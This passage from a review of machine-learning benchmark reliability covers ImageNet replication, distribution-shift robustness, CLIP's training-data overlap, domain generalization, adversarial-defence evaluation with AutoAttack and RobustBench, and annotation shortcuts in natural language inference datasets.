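- L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap, the effect of having tuned models to the old test images.
- L(D) − L(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images.
- L(D′) − L(S′) is chance, which with 10,000 images amounts to about one point either way.

Nobody can separate tuning from a difference in the images by looking at one model. With many models it becomes possible, because later models are the product of more tuning on the same test set. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, and gains on the old images should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. The opposite happened. The results lie close to a straight line:

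new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to slightly more than one additional point on the new one. The order of models hardly changed. The model in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but their scores on the old test set had differed by only 0.4 points.

The slope above 1 might suggest that better models are also more robust, but harder images alone would produce it. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and each image a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

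accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount inside the brackets. A loss of 0.33 would take AlexNet from 56.5% to 43.4% and the best model from 82.9% to 73.2%. The measured figures were 44.0% and 72.2%, so one constant reproduces both to within about a point.

Recht and colleagues found more direct evidence that the choice of images matters. They built two more test sets from the same candidates, using images that workers had selected more often. The average change in accuracy was −11.8 points for the original set, which had an average selection rate of 73%, −3.2 points for the set at 85%, and +2.1 points for the set at 93%. All three sets had correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that corrected for statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was put together and estimated a drop of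 only 3.6%.

This is strong evidence against the idea that years of competition had produced models good only at the old test images, but it does not rule out every kind of overfitting. If any amount of tuning to one test set lowered every model's score on a new one by the same few points, the models would rank in the same order and the line would look much the same.

### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

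Since more accurate models do better on shifted images anyway, a higher score on such images need not mean greater robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed to subtract what ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the remainder effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from acc₁, and it comes from a line fitted to models trained without any robustness method.

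Take a model with 80% on ImageNet. The line from the replication predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If the model scores 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a transformed scale, so their predictions differ slightly.)

A method can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse. Suppose a new training method lowers the same model's accuracy to 70% on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNetV2. The line now predicts 57.5% on ImageNetV2, so effective robustness rises to 2.5 points, although the model makes more mistakes on both test sets. Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted set, here −10 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

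They then evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts. One of the natural test sets was ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. Eighty-six of the models used a robustness method, such as special data augmentation or training on adversarial examples.

Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Among models not trained in the standard way, effective robustness under image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05, and the other natural shifts gave similar results. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average, but training on them did not make models robust to new datasets.

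Adversarially trained models did have high effective robustness to one kind of natural shift, the small changes between neighbouring frames of a video. On one of the two video datasets, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points, so an ordinary network would still have been the better choice.

The main exception was training on much more data, which helped on several shifts. But the gains on ImageNetV2 were only about one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. ImageNetV2 is unlikely to show the benefits of augmentation, because its pictures are clean photographs from the same site and period as the originals, and resistance to noise or blur helps little with those.

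### Paintings, blurred photographs and French shops

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, using their own natural shifts. One of these, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami and toys. ImageNet's builders had asked for photographs only, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen few such images.

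| Network | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Error on the same 200 ImageNet classes (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 7.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about 10 times more labelled images | 62.8 | 7.0 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on speckle noise | 62.1 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 58.9 | 7.1 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 57.8 | 7.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 53.2 | 8.0 | 45.2 |
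| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 68.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 58.7 | 6.8 | 51.9 |

AugMix and DeepAugment, which had done well on ImageNet-C, together cut the error on renditions by more than ten points and left the error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. The two methods also helped on real blurry photographs, but less than on artificial blur. More labelled data hardly helped. Adversarial training gave the smallest gap between the two test sets but the worst results on both, so robustness shouldn't be judged by the gap alone.

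The same methods helped little, if at all, on other shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Error was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error on French pictures to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographs that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the garment was hidden, no method did much better than its accuracy on ordinary test images would predict.

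The two teams disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. When Taori and colleagues tested ImageNet-R, they found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues favour an explanation based on texture. Networks trained on photographs depend heavily on surface texture. Paintings and embroidery change that texture, and these augmentations distort it. French shops differ in architecture and design, and training on distorted textures does not prepare a network for those differences. Synthetic gains thus seem to transfer to natural shifts that change images in a similar way, much as Mintun and colleagues found among artificial corruptions.

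### CLIP and the drawings in its training data

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, looked far more robust than any of these networks. It learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web images and classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. An open version trained on LAION-400M scores 62.9% on ImageNet and 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. The usual line predicts about 14% on the sketches for a network trained on ImageNet that scores 68% on the standard test set.

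Sketches are out-of-distribution for ImageNet but common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP also did better on test images that resembled its training data. Its accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no close counterpart and up to 69% on duplicated ones.

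This correlation could arise because common objects are both easier to recognise and more often drawn. The team therefore removed web images similar to the test images and retrained CLIP. They measured similarity using an existing CLIP model's internal features. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was closer to the test image than that picture was. The remaining web data was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet was.

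Removing close copies of the ImageNet-Sketch test images meant deleting 8.3 million of about 200 million training images. CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, which was still 30 points above the prediction for an ImageNet-trained network. For ImageNet-R, deleting 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

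The deletion left many drawings in the dataset. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed close matches but left sketches of cats and houses. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the earlier pruned dataset, or about 11 million images. Their team, which partly overlapped with the earlier one, set out to remove the whole style.

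They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. Only the images it marked as natural with high confidence, 57 million in all, went into the new training set. They also cleaned the test sets, because several collections of renditions contained photographs and vice versa. The table shows CLIP's average accuracy on the cleaned test sets after training on equally large datasets.

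| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so the team expects it to persist at larger scales. This is an extrapolation, since many current models train on billions of images.

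Familiar styles explain only part of CLIP's robustness. The version trained only on natural images kept all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. The ordinary CLIP's score on sketches is a fair measure of how well it recognises sketches, but it is misleading as evidence about styles that the training data lacks.

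### Plain training against specialised methods

Researchers in domain generalization have tried to produce this kind of transfer deliberately. They train a model on several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on a kind absent from training, such as sketches. They have proposed dozens of algorithms, most of which look for features that stay useful across the training domains.

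Every domain generalization algorithm has settings to choose, which is difficult because researchers aren't supposed to have data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observed that many papers did not explain how they chose these settings. Some might have used the test data, so tuning could account for the reported differences between algorithms.

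DomainBed, a shared testbed, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, with 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the experiment three times. One of the nine was empirical risk minimization, which is ordinary training on the pooled images without special treatment of domains. With settings chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, and the eight specialised algorithms ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Under the two other selection rules, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average.

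How settings were chosen could matter more than the algorithm. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours are a misleading clue, an algorithm called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when settings were chosen without data from the test domain. With that data, the scores rose to 70.2% and 58.5%, so the algorithm's advantage of nearly 12 points depended on access to the test domain.

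Ordinary training in DomainBed also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, probably because it used a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not think this refutes the earlier work, since the same improvements might help the competing methods too. But much of the reported progress was measured against a weak baseline.

These benchmarks have since become less useful for testing generalization. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains within the standard datasets are not well separated, and that CLIP already does well on these datasets without further training. The paper suggests training data contamination as a possible reason and proposes a test on a wider range of domains and classes.

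### Hardt's case: rankings carry over

Accuracy on one image dataset is clearly a poor guide to accuracy on others. Shirali and Hardt give another example in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. They rebuilt ImageNet from web images by searching captions alone, and models trained on the original did much worse on the new version. They attribute the drop to ImageNet's builders choosing pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical examples of each class.

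In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts all this but defends benchmarks because rankings replicate to a surprising degree, even though accuracies do not. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, a benchmark succeeded if it led researchers to the better design, even if the accuracies did not hold up on other test sets.

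ImageNetV2 supports this only up to a point, because its classes and source were the same as ImageNet's and the models had all trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, removed those similarities. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, and made it as different as they could:

- None of the classes occurs in ImageNet, and they are arbitrary and mostly unrelated, with no counterpart to ImageNet's many breeds of dog.
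- The images come from a web crawl, LAION-5B, and no person checked them. A language model chose each image by comparing its caption with the dictionary definition of the class.
- The labels are much noisier as a result.

A network trained to tell ImageNet images from ImageNot images was right 97% of the time. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They fixed the number of tuning runs per model in advance, because they already knew the ImageNet ranking and might otherwise have kept tuning until each model landed in its expected place. They widened the search only if some models failed to train at all.

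The models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracies were far lower on ImageNot, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. When each model's accuracy was expressed as a multiple of AlexNet's, the results on the two datasets fit a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. These architectures brought general gains, in the sense that they also helped on images nobody had considered when designing them.

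Hardt's group has a partial explanation for why messy labels did so little harm. Label errors lower every model's score, but they need not change which model is ahead. The group has proved that when annotators are unreliable, collecting a single label per image is best for ranking models, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed the wider evidence in 2025 and likewise found that ImageNet rankings are largely stable across datasets and metrics.

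### Where the ranking argument runs out

The nine architectures span a decade and 28 points of ImageNet accuracy, whereas the top entries on a leaderboard often differ by a fraction of a point. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that models of similar ability can have overlapping error bars. They also chose architectures that had been influential and widely available, which made designs that worked only on ImageNet less likely to be included. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the field's large improvements, but weaker evidence about the hundreds of small ones.

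It also compares designs that share the same training data. Rankings can reverse when the data differs. The LAION-trained CLIP has lower standard accuracy than an ImageNet network that scores 68%, but it is about 35 points more accurate on sketches. A similar problem arises when choosing among models like CLIP. *LOVM* (2023) tested whether ImageNet accuracy predicts which of them will do best on a range of other datasets. It found that a single fixed order does not capture how the ranking changes between datasets, especially outside ordinary photographs.

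An old benchmark can also lose its ability to rank models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared the original labels with a corrected set that allows several answers per image. Among the weaker half of the models, accuracy on the two sets of labels rose closely together (a slope of 0.86). Among the stronger models the relationship was looser, and some models' predictions matched the corrected labels better than the original labels did. Further gains on the original labels may partly reflect skill at predicting the annotators' mistakes.

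Models with higher standard accuracy can do worse after a shift. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites 2024 work by Sanyal and colleagues in which noisy training labels and irrelevant features together produced this negative relationship.

Even where the ranking holds, it may reflect little besides general skill. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) raises this point about language models. A model that does well on data like its training data tends to do well on most other data, so two shifted test sets will usually appear to agree. The paper proposes removing the part of each score that ordinary performance predicts, much as effective robustness does, and then checking whether the remainders still agree. By that standard, Taori and colleagues' correlation of 0.24 is more relevant to robustness research than the near-perfect agreement on raw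 accuracy.

A hospital or a car maker also cannot judge from a ranking whether the best model is good enough to use. That depends on the model's error rate where it will be used, and error rate is the quantity that transfers worst from one test set to another.

Hardt limits the argument to the ImageNet era, when models shared a training set and performed one task. Developers of today's language models choose their own training data, and the models' rankings combine many tasks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarised his view that current benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

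## Defences tuned to the standard adversarial attack

ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 test every model on the same images. In an adversarial test, an attacker computes perturbations for one particular model, so the score depends partly on how good the attack is. A defence can raise its score by making the model resist small changes, or by making the attack fail to find harmful changes that still exist.

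### Threat models and robust accuracy

A threat model is a set of assumptions about which changes an attacker may make to an image and what the attacker knows. Most research limits the size of the change, δ, with one of three measures. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each colour value separately. At 8/255, a common limit for small photographs, no value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may change by more than 8. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits apply to the change as a whole, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, rather than a black-box attacker, who can only submit images and look at the outputs.

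Write Δ for the set of allowed changes. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that model f classifies correctly under every one of them:

robust accuracy(f) = (1/n) Σ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single harmful change is enough for an image to count as an error. ImageNet-C instead averages accuracy over corruptions chosen independently of the model.

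Nobody can check every allowed change to an image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no efficient method is known. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search for harmful changes, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack changes its answer on 400 of those, robust accuracy is at most 50%. The score from one attack is only an upper bound, and the true figure could be much lower, because the attack may have missed some harmful changes. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that some of the model's correct answers hold under every allowed change, but this bound is often far below the true figure.

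Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and this bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran two versions of one attack on the same network, each with a different formula for the error the attack tries to increase. One version left accuracy at 89.5% and the other reduced it to zero.

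### Obfuscated gradients

Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which this happens:

- **Shattered gradients:** the defence includes a step that jumps instead of varying smoothly, or causes numerical errors, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
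- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence adds randomness, and a gradient computed on one run misleads the attack on the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients:** the computation is so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows too large to use.

Croce and Hein give a very simple case. Multiply all of a classifier's output scores by 1,000. The highest score is still the highest, so the classifier gives the same answer to every possible image and its robust accuracy cannot change. But its predicted probabilities move so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One published network had outputs large enough to cause this without any deliberate scaling. A gradient attack left its accuracy at 79.7%, while a combination of attacks brought it down to 40.2%. (Its developers had avoided the trap and reported 43.2%.)

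Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, were said to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues audited all nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The attacks stayed within the threat model of each original paper, so larger changes to the images do not explain their success. One of the seven was a detection method that its developers had not meant as a defence.

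The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial images that an attack generates during training. The version by Madry and colleagues (2018) kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so the network's input changes in jumps. Its developers reported 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. In their own tests, images computed against a different network lowered accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. An attack designed to handle the jumps later reduced accuracy to 30%, which is 17 points below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The original result had suggested a 33-point gain. Athalye and colleagues attributed the loss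 to the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

They also listed five warning signs:

- a single-step attack beats a repeated one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no size limit still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds harmful changes that the attack missed;
- a larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

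They cautioned that the list might not catch every case. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers nevertheless began to treat passing the checklist as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound. This is another example of Goodhart's problem, with the checklist as the target.

### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues advised developers to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Developers took the advice, and the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

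Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of most defences to that of a baseline model, which meant that those defences added no robustness. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

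The team chose 13 defences that each illustrated a different idea, so the fact that all 13 failed can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the field. But the team chose them before knowing the results and reported every case. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

### AutoAttack and the published ranking

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a strong test that does not depend on the skill or effort of a defence's own developers. It runs four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. Three use gradients, and the fourth is a black-box attack based on random search. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds.

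They applied it to 49 models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one, where the two differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Most developers had therefore overestimated robustness only modestly, but the large errors were concentrated among the models that had seemed best. The table shows five of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255.

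| Model | Published robust accuracy (%) | Published rank | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | AutoAttack rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 68.7 | 1 | 36.5 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 66.9 | 2 | 26.9 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 62.5 | 3 | 59.5 | 1 |
| Alayrac and colleagues (2019) | 56.3 | 9 | 56.0 | 2 |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 47.0 | 17 | 44.0 | 10 |

Across all 25 models, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.36. The two apparent leaders were less robust than Madry's network, which was already a standard baseline. Hardt's argument that model rankings hold even when accuracies change applies to models that face the same test. Here each team had run its own test, and models tested with weaker attacks ranked higher.

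Relying on a single attack still inflates scores. The tables in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) include scores for 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models under both a long-running gradient attack and AutoAttack, measured on 1,000 images. Scores were 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under the gradient attack. One model scored 2.4 points above another under the gradient attack but 0.7 points below it under AutoAttack, although with so few images that reversal could be chance.

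### What RobustBench fixes and what it leaves out

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It limits perturbations to 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for small photographs and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. Its organisers rerun the tests themselves. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because standard attacks tend to fail on these for reasons other than robustness.

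AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets these rules. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so a tiny change in the image causes abrupt changes in the network's internal signals. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and a simple attack adapted to the defence reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack's black-box attack was far more effective than its gradient attacks on this model, so Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning that appears whenever the black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieve.

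Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The organisers of RobustBench agree, but argue that a fixed test is accurate for most models once the rules exclude the kinds that are difficult to evaluate. Decent evidence supports this claim. Extra attacks lowered the scores of the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 by at most 0.06 points. On Madry's network, which researchers had attacked for years, the best and second-best known attacks differed by 0.03 points. For conventional adversarially trained networks, the test's upper bound on robustness is probably close to the true figure.

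The drawback is that some defences have no standard measurement, and large overestimates still occur among them. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes work on diffusion-based purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before classification. Evaluations that made only one random cleaning attempt, or computed gradients incorrectly, had overestimated its robustness. The same review reports obfuscated gradients in TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, under some settings.

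Developers can also tune their defences to a fixed test. For this reason, RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and it lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

Others object to the threat model itself. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors spot AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 almost perfectly, so a real attacker would rarely escape detection. It also reports that AutoAttack is less effective on larger images. The detection result matters for systems that screen their inputs, but a detector is itself a defence, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated several that had looked reliable when tested against attacks not designed for them.

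AutoAttack is also too strong to distinguish between models without adversarial training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all such models scored below 10% under it, so the paper used weaker attacks for its main comparison. In two training set-ups, robustness appeared to improve under the weaker attacks but did not change under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant.

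### Training for one perturbation and testing on another

Even a perfect measurement of robust accuracy covers only the changes in Δ. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resistance to one type of change can rule out resistance to another. In their artificial task, a model must predict a label of +1 or −1. One input feature usually equals the label. Many others are mostly noise and are informative only when added together.

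An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature slightly, which is enough to reverse the class they jointly indicate but hardly affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature, but its limit is too small to shift all the weak ones. A classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones. For suitable limits on the two attacks, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across them, no better than always giving the same answer.

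The conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, networks trained against several types of change at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each type alone. The MNIST network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks appeared to resist all three because it had learned to obfuscate its gradients, although nobody had designed it to do so. Attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

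In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test on 100 ImageNet classes. They used 32 attacks, covering several strengths of five types: the three size limits, changes to the values that JPEG compression stores, and elastic distortion, which bends the image slightly. Training against strong elastic distortion generally raised accuracy on that attack but lowered it on all the other types. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against everything else. A developer competing on an ℓ∞ leaderboard would therefore choose ℓ∞ training, the less general of the two methods.

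However, among the RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images and new test sets. This may be partly because they often had higher ordinary accuracy. When Taori and colleagues allowed for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, they found almost no such link with new photographs. Croce and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training made models worse at detecting when an image was of an unfamiliar kind.

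One response is to test defences on attacks that their developers did not train for, as Kang's team proposed in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Another is to replace the ℓp limits with a limit on how different the altered image looks from the original. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this and reports that training with the new limit also improves robustness to types of attack not used in training.

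### The leaderboard in 2026 and the cost on clean images

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The newest RobustBench entry dated from 2024. The leading model in each category uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. In the table, CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the last column averages over all models for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of identical design.

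| Category | Top model, clean images (%) | Top model, robust accuracy (%) | Best ordinary model, clean images (%) | Average loss on clean images, same design (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

The last column gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, since the best ordinary models also differ from the robust ones in design and often in training data. The estimate is still approximate, because the ordinary accuracies come from separate publications with their own training recipes.

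Despite this trade-off, accuracy has risen on both clean and attacked images. Madry's 2018 network scored 87.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 44.0% under AutoAttack. The leading entry in 2021 scored 92.2% and 66.6%, and the current leader scores 93.6% and 75.3%. AutoAttack makes these figures comparable, and the improvement within this threat model is large. The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the entries differ in network design, training budget and use of synthetic images, and cites evidence that very large synthetic datasets can make robustness estimates too optimistic.

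Whether a robust model is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the best ordinary ImageNet model gets 91.0% of clean images right and none of the attacked ones, while the top robust model gets 78.8% of clean images and 62.1% of attacked ones right. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 16% of the images. The threshold is lower if a mistake under attack does more damage than an ordinary one, as it might in a system that screens for banned content.

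## Answers that can be guessed from flaws in the test set

A model can score too high on a fixed set of questions if the questions contain clues to their answers, just as it can score too high for adversarial robustness if the attack was weak. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in a dataset but is not part of the intended task. Some of the best-documented shortcuts come from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first.

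The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The three possible labels are entailment (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradiction (it must be false) and neutral (it could be true or false). Nobody should be able to do this task from the hypothesis alone.

### Clues in the second sentence

The two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, came from online crowdworkers. Each worker received a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had fallen into habits. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote:

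- for entailment, "There are at least three people on a loading dock";
- for neutral, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family";
- for contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

Workers often made an entailed sentence by dropping details such as gender or number, a neutral one by adding a purpose, and a contradiction by adding a negation. These patterns are called annotation artefacts. The instructions may have encouraged some of them. Their sample answer for entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

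To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if the word is equally common under every label. It would be log 3 for a word that occurred only in contradictions, which make up about a third of the data. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were more common in contradictions. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. No single word was very common, so the clues must come from many different writing habits.

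They then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. This is a hypothesis-only baseline.

| Test set | Always choosing the commonest label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 |

Other datasets have the same flaw. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested a model that sees only the hypothesis on ten datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), the model did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label.

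Gururangan and colleagues examined how much full models, which read both sentences, relied on these clues. They called a test item easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise. The best of their three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But the scores on hard items are also evidence that the models used the premise, because a model that followed exactly the classifier's clues would get every hard item wrong.

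Deleting the easy items can create new clues to the answers. If the designers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then indicate that the correct label was one of the other two.

### HANS and the word-overlap rules

Other shortcuts involve both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using three rules of thumb based on words the two sentences share. They built HANS, a challenge set (a test set designed to expose one suspected weakness) on which these rules fail. The table gives one pair for each rule, in which the hypothesis does not follow but the rule implies that it does. The last column shows how often BERT, a leading language model at the time, was right on such pairs.

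| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
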